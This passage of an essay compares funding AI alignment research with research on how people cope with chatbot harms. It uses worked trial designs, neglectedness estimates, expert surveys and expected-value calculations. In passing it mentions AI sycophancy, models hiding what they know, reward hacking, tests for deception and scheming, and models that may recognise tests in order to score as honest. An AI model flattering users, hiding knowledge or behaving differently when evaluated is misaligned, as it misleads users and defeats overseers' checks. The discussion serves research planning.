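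Safer models can also make warnings less useful. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 replies are sycophantic, it gives 180 correct warnings and 40 false ones. If an update reduces the sycophantic replies to 20, it gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and people may reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

In other ways the approaches strengthen each other, and their effects can multiply, as in the voice-clone fraud example. They also fail in different places, since an update leaves other companies' models unchanged and a workshop misses people who never attend. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends starting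 from the harm, rather than the model, and then choosing where to intervene.

### A trial that would compare them

No trial seems to have assigned some people to a safer model and others to preparation, and then followed both. A university could run one with four groups of first-year students:

| | No preparation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary chatbot** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Chatbot trained against sycophancy** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

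Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show which approach helps more, and group 4 would show whether the two work better together. The preparation could be a workshop in September followed by warnings during conversations. Researchers could also test a change of setting, such as a daily time limit, by splitting each group in two. Chatbot trials have used crossed designs like this, including the one in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026).

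The researchers would need their own chatbot service, like the one Velez and colleagues built, to keep the models fixed all year. In September, December and May, they would measure the students' time with friends, loneliness and regret about decisions. They should also record which other chatbots the students use, because some students in group 3 may go elsewhere for flattery.

In May, all four groups would do the same tasks with the same chatbot, which would give some wrong answers and some right ones. If students who had used the safer model accepted more wrong answers than group 1 did, this would be direct evidence of risk compensation. If the prepared students rejected more right answers, the teaching would have made them distrust accurate information. The researchers could then track which students kept using the chatbot for another month, as Guingrich and Graziano did after their trial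 of Replika.

The trial would need about 1,600 people in each of its four groups at the end, or 6,400 altogether, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between groups 2 and 3. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects would take twice as many, 12,800. The trial would have to start with more people than this because some would drop out. Only 37.1% of the chatbot users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed answered again a year later, and about a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. At that response rate, the larger trial would have to start with 34,500 students, more than most universities have, so several universities would need to take part. At a hypothetical $200 per student, it would cost $6.9 million, most of a $10 million grant.

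## Methods for comparing the two programmes

The trial with four groups of students would take more than a year to produce results. A funder who has to decide sooner can use quicker methods, but these all rely partly on guesses and favour some kinds of work over others, so the choice of method can determine which programme ranks first.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often rank problems by *importance* (how much is at stake), *tractability* (how far extra effort helps) and *neglectedness* (how little effort there is now). If each factor has the right units, multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar:

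*good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)*

"% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Take dependence on chatbots, with invented numbers. Let a *well-being-year* be one person's well-being over one year. Suppose solving the whole problem would be worth 1 million well-being-years, so that each 1% is worth 10,000. Suppose also that 1% more resources would solve another 0.05% of the problem. If researchers now spend $50 million on it, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase, and

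*10,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 1,000 well-being-years per extra $1 million*

If they already spent $500 million, the same $1 million would be a 0.2% increase and would gain only 100 well-being-years.

In practice, people often replace the units with scores, which don't cancel. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave areas of technical safety research up to three dots for each factor. Making models averse to power, making them honest and teaching them to make moral decisions all got three dots for importance and neglectedness and two for tractability, so the ratings can't help anyone choose between them. Three dots for neglectedness could mean that a handful of people were working on a problem or that nobody was.

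Scoring also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. Hendrycks and his co-author considered power-averseness fairly tractable partly because almost nobody had worked on it, which was also their reason for calling it neglected. But they did assess whether progress in an area would also make AI more capable in general, which the three factors leave out. This matters here because some alignment research helps companies build more powerful products, while a school workshop doesn't.

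The formula favours small fields, where any grant is a large percentage increase. This can be misleading. A field may be small because earlier researchers made no progress. Some work also needs a minimum amount of money. Half the student trial's budget, for example, would fund a trial too small to detect the effect.

### Counting money, people and papers

To estimate neglectedness, a funder must find out how much effort already goes into each programme. The largest sums are hard to classify. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but doesn't say how much of this is for model safety and how much for research on young people. Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* mentions at least $1 billion over a year, but that sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes.

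Some smaller grants are clearly for research on people. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) commits $5 million to independent studies of 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* adds $2 million, partly for shared tools to measure AI's effects on children. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that $50 million went to 163 American nonprofits exploring how to use AI. This money is a borderline case. Some of the nonprofits work in local journalism, and Narayanan and Kapoor count protecting the press as resilience, but a funder interested only in research would leave the money out.

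The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. The programme's stated aim is societal resilience, and one project studies how automation affects operators' skills. But at least four of the 20 study how AI agents behave, which is closer to alignment evaluation.

For technical work, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. The tests of agents are mostly capability evaluations, so not all of this money is for alignment either. Neither sum includes what AI companies spend on aligning their own models, which may be far more.

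These gaps have a large effect on the estimate of neglectedness. Suppose a funder wants to give $10 million to research on AI and young people. If OpenAI's $7 million is the only existing funding, the grant would increase the total by 143%. If a quarter of the Foundation's $130 million also goes to such research, the existing total is $39.5 million and the increase is only 25%. The estimate therefore varies nearly sixfold depending on one unpublished figure.

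The number of good proposals left unfunded may be a better guide to what extra money would achieve. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications, and outside reviewers shortlisted 82. The 62 shortlisted projects that got no grant could have used up to £12.4 million more. They might not have succeeded, but their number suggests that this work was short of money more than ideas.

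Headcounts can also be misleading. The institute names 48 leaders for its 20 projects, and many of them have university posts with other duties. If each leader spent a fifth of their time on the project, together they would equal fewer than ten full-time researchers. A count of "AI safety researchers" might also leave out a psychologist who studies lonely chatbot users but include an engineer who makes a model follow instructions better because customers will pay for it.

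Counting papers is a relatively easy way to compare the two programmes. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers contained such words.

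They found 6 company papers and 16 university papers about behavioural effects on users, and none covered addiction or relationships with AI. These counts are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear, because the search terms mixed the two programmes. The terms included "sycophancy", which both programmes study, and "reward-hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They didn't include "loneliness" or "overreliance", so the search would have missed some studies of users.

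The count is also out of date, because most of the experiments on loneliness, dependence and skill described above appeared after March 2025. Many of them also came from psychologists and doctors outside these 11 institutions. Strauss and colleagues classify 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies' as safety and reliability research, far above the 1% to 2% of AI publications that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite. The two figures use different definitions of safety and different sets of papers, so by choosing between them a funder could make safety research look either neglected or fairly well supplied.

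### Asking experts

Funders can also ask experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research. Each expert rated the areas they knew from 1 to 5. They rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

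Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings. The highest score, 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), went to forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow. Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion came third. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored well overall, while theoretical work scored badly.

Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 19.8 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the results because too few people rated them, and they warn against treating the ranking as settled.

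This survey couldn't settle whether alignment or resilience should come first, even with thousands of respondents. It deliberately covered only technical work, leaving out governance and research on social factors, so respondents didn't have to compare a test for deception with a trial on loneliness. Its definition of tractability also favours work that produces measurable results within two years. A harm like the student's might qualify as important only if an expert added up many small losses. A loss of $10 for each of 1 billion users would reach the $10 billion threshold, but an expert asked about "severe harm" may picture a single disaster.

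The experts may also have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. The ratings were therefore informed, but they came from people with a stake in the result, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much that stake affected their answers. A survey meant to settle the dispute could also recruit public health researchers and psychologists, and have everyone rate work from both programmes. If each group put its own work first, the funder would know how much the average depended on who answered.

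One expert can produce a more consistent ranking by applying the same standards throughout. In 2020, Critch gave ten areas of AI research scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent disasters comparable to human extinction, what people could learn from them, and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". This table shows four of the areas.

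| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what a user prefers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding how models work inside | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Making AI and its developers accountable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave low scores to research that companies would do anyway and high scores to research that helps many people and AI systems live together. About half his reason for writing was that he worried aligning one system with one user would not be enough to keep humanity safe. His ranking therefore reflects a view that people who put alignment first would dispute, but he states it openly, and they can replace his scores with their own.

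An area's rank also depends on the year. If we multiply helpfulness by neglect, which Critch did not do, research on how models work inside ranks second among the ten areas on the 2020 figures (8 × 6 = 48) but joint fifth on the 2030 figures (8 × 2 = 16). A funder whose grant will take several years to produce results should therefore estimate how neglected the area will be by then.

His reasoning also applies to research on people, which he did not score as a separate category. He argues that technical work helps most when it shows that a demand on companies is feasible. As long as nobody has a good measure of dependence, a company can say that a rule against causing it would be unworkable. Researchers who published such a measure would make that claim harder to defend, even if their work didn't itself reduce anyone's dependence.

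Large groups of experts can look for points of agreement. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing of one such report, starting from existing reports and research agendas. They sent a draft to a steering committee and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The final version calls the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research". The contributors included academics, AI company staff and government institute staff, so this is better evidence of neglect than one person's score.

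This kind of agreement is less useful for choosing between programmes, because contributors can add a priority to a list without giving anything up, but ranking it above another would start an argument. The Singapore agenda lists resilience beside the other three pillars but does not indicate which should get the next grant. It also leaves out policy research, which people who put institutions first would consider its main omission.

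It helps to identify harms that may not mainly need more research. For AI-generated sexual images of children, for example, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. A research grant might therefore achieve less there than work on rules or enforcement.

### A worked example

None of these methods gives the two programmes a common unit. An expected-value calculation is an attempt to provide one by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability and by the share of the harm that a grant would remove. The population figure in the table below is about right, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* reports that ChatGPT alone has 1 billion users. The other inputs are assumptions.

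| | Losing control of AI | Diffuse harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumed harm** | 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives | 0.001 well-being-years lost per user each year |
| **Expected loss** | 80 million lives | 1 million well-being-years a year |
| **Share that $10 million removes** | 1 part in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| **Saving** | 800 lives | 1,000 well-being-years a year |
| **Saving in years** | 32,000 life-years, at 40 per life | 1,000 for each year the benefit lasts |

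On these assumptions, the alignment grant does 32 times as much good as one year's benefit from the resilience grant. But if the alignment grant removes only one part in 10 million of the risk, it saves 8 lives, or 320 life-years, and the resilience grant does more good. The two are equal at about one part in 3.2 million. The calculation shows that the answer depends most on the share of risk removed, but it can't settle the dispute because researchers have no way to tell which of these shares is right.

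One way to check such a number is to calculate what solving the whole problem would cost at that rate. If $10 million always removed one part in 100,000 of the risk of losing control, removing all of it would cost $1 trillion. At one part in 10 million, it would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. At 0.1% for each $10 million, removing all of the diffuse harm would cost only $10 billion.

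Costs wouldn't stay constant, but the comparison suggests that the version in which resilience wins makes pessimistic assumptions about alignment and optimistic ones about resilience. If the resilience grant also removed only one part in 100,000 of the harm it targets, it would save 10 well-being-years a year. This example therefore favours resilience only if everyday harm is far easier to reduce than the risk of losing control. That may be true, since schools can run a workshop now and nobody has a proven way to align a system more capable than people.

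The *time horizon*, the period over which the funder counts benefits, matters almost as much. If the resilience grant kept saving 1,000 well-being-years a year, it would match the original 32,000 after 32 years. A change in how schools teach might last that long, but a warning adapted to one chatbot would not. If the benefit halved every year, the total would never exceed 2,000.

Counting future generations favours alignment. Suppose extinction would also prevent ten future lives of 80 years each for every person alive now. The loss per person alive rises from 40 years to 840, and the pessimistic saving rises from 320 life-years to 6,720. The alignment grant would then be ahead again, unless the resilience grant's benefit lasted about seven years or more. Some philosophers would object to counting future people this way, because they don't think people who never exist have lost anything.

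The table also counts a life-year as equal to a well-being-year, but the funder has to choose this *exchange rate*. In the pessimistic version, alignment does better in the one-year comparison if a life-year is worth more than about three well-being-years. Someone who thinks death is a different kind of loss from loneliness might set a rate that high. Others would set it below one, because many of the years saved would contain illness or unhappiness.

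A funder must also decide whether tiny losses add up at all. If the harm were spread evenly, each user would lose 0.001 well-being-years, or about nine hours, a year, and the grant would give each of them back about half a minute. Many people would rather save eight lives than give a billion people half a minute each. But the average would be the same if 1 million people each lost a whole year of well-being and the rest lost nothing. The grant would then spare 1,000 people that loss, which seems much more like saving lives. The funder therefore needs to know how the harm is distributed as well as its average.

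Expected-value calculations favour options with huge stakes and uncertain inputs, since a small probability multiplied by 8 billion lives is still a large number. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate that probability reliably. There is also a statistical problem, which decision analysts call the *optimiser's curse*. When a funder picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate is probably too high, because errors in its favour helped to put it on top. The problem is worst for the most uncertain estimates, so the funder should discount those more heavily.

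### Paying to find out, or splitting the money

When a calculation depends so much on unknown inputs, it may be better to study those inputs before spending the rest of the money. The *value of information* is how much better a decision would be, on average, if the funder knew more. Suppose a foundation can do 100 units of good by spending $10 million on alignment. Spending the same money on resilience would do 300 units if everyday harm is large and 20 if it is small, and the foundation thinks there is a 25% chance that it is large. On average, resilience would do 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 20 = 90 units, so without more information the foundation should choose alignment.

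If a perfect study revealed the size of the harm, the foundation would switch to resilience a quarter of the time and gain 300 units. Otherwise it would stay with alignment and gain 100. The average is 150, so the information is worth 50 units, or half as much as the original grant. A more realistic study might detect a large harm 80% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. The average is then

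*0.25 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.75 × (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 100) = 137 units*

The foundation also has to pay for the study. If the good it does is proportional to the money it has left, it can spend up to 27% of its budget, or $2.7 million, on the study and still expect to do more good than without it. A study that cost $6.9 million, as the student trial did, would leave too little money to act on the result. The same study would be worth its price to a foundation with more than about $26 million to give away. Large funders therefore have a stronger reason to pay for such trials, and smaller ones could use the published results for free.

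This method tends to recommend more research, which is in researchers' interest. But a study has no value to a funder if they would choose alignment whatever it found, or if the results come too late to affect the choice. Quick, rough evidence may be more useful. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Such monitoring is cheap and could help a funder decide where to look, though it can't measure how many people are affected.

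The foundation could also divide its money between the programmes. If the first $5 million in each programme does more good than the second $5 million, a mixed *portfolio* of grants can do more good than putting everything into one programme.

| | First $5 million | Second $5 million | Total for all $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Resilience** | 55 | 25 | 80 |

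Splitting the money gives 60 + 55 = 115 units, more than funding either programme alone would give. It also gives some protection if the alignment work fails, because the resilience work might still help.

The case for splitting is weaker for a small funder in a large field. If others already spend $500 million on alignment, an extra $10 million is too little to change how much good the next dollar does. The funder might then do best to give everything to whichever programme is short of money, and let other funders supply the balance. An equal split also appeals for reasons unrelated to results, since it offends nobody and spares the funder from deciding which argument is better.

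### The streetlight effect

The *streetlight effect* in research funding is the tendency for money to go to work whose success is easy to judge, regardless of the work's value. The name comes from an old joke about a man who dropped his keys somewhere else but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Suppose a grants officer has two proposals that are equally likely to work. One would raise a model's honesty score, which would be worth 50 units, and a success would have a 90% chance of being visible by the end of the grant. The other would help students keep their friendships, which would be worth 100 units, but a success would have only a 30% chance of being visible by then. An officer who has to report visible successes will value the proposals at 50 × 0.9 = 45 and 100 × 0.3 = 30, and will choose the honesty proposal even though the friendship proposal would be worth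 twice as much.

This can happen without bad faith. The officer's manager has to judge her work by something, and a score that rose from 90 to 95 is easy to report. Official criteria can have the same effect, as when O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability as measurable progress, or when the AI Security Institute chose harms it could feasibly track.

The effect also works against some alignment research. Tests of everyday flattery produce clear scores, while research on whether a model hides what it knows may produce nothing usable for years. In the expert survey, research on getting models to reveal such hidden knowledge scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for what $10 million could achieve. Theoretical work generally ranked near the bottom. The ratings alone can't show whether this is the streetlight effect or whether the experts are right that theory helps less.

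People who favour measurable work can reasonably reply that work can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a funder supports ten teams at $1 million a year each, and only three have a workable approach. If results are visible after a year, the funder can drop the other seven and give all $10 million to the three. If not, it keeps paying all ten, and only $3 million a year goes to good work. In this example, a field whose results are hard to judge would have to be more than three times as valuable per dollar of good work to make up for the waste.

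The reply assumes that the visible results are a good guide. If an honesty score mainly reflects a model's ability to recognise tests, the funder may drop the wrong seven teams. A field can also show measurable early progress even when its final outcomes are hard to judge. For example, researchers who want to protect students' friendships can check after a month whether the students are calling their friends more often, long before they know whether the change will last. A funder could therefore require early checks from both programmes and accept that some important outcomes will take longer to observe.

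### Whether the programmes compete

All these methods assume that more resources for one programme means fewer for the other. Critics of research on AI takeover often make a similar assumption about attention when they argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is causing now.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various effects of AI, for example by how likely they were and how much they would matter.

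The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, their readers also thought AI was somewhat more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Across the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

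In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support this for public concern, at least just after people have read a few headlines. They don't show whether the programmes compete for money, because no participant had to divide a budget. A foundation that spends more on one programme has less for the other, even if people worry about both kinds of harm.

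Attention to one kind of harm might help the other programme. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, good evidence about cases like the student's could build support for AI regulation, including rules on dangerous models. It could equally lead politicians to pass a law on chatbots for teenagers and regulate AI no further.

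How much the two programmes compete for money depends on who funds them. Within the OpenAI Foundation's resilience budget, a dollar spent on model safety can't be spent on research on young people. But a health charity that pays for a trial on loneliness would probably never have funded alignment. If $8 million of a $10 million resilience grant comes from such charities and $2 million from people who would otherwise have funded alignment, then alignment loses $2 million. Counting the full $10 million would overstate that loss fivefold.

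Researchers could study directly whether the two programmes compete for funding by following funders' budgets over time. If a foundation's spending on alignment fell whenever it started a programme on young people, the two would be competing. If spending on both grew, that would be weaker evidence that they don't compete, because alignment spending might have grown faster without the new programme.

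The two programmes probably compete less for people than for money. A psychologist who runs trials can't easily replace an engineer who studies the inside of a model, so hiring one seldom means losing the other. But both programmes need people who can build a chatbot service for an experiment, analyse millions of conversations without exposing users, or design a test that remains valid when the model changes. Few of these people could work full time on both programmes, so choosing which one they work on is hard to avoid, even with plenty of money.

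Some work belongs to both programmes, such as human experiments from which developers would learn which patterns of replies to test for. A funder who has to assign such an experiment to one programme before paying for it might reject it as belonging to neither.
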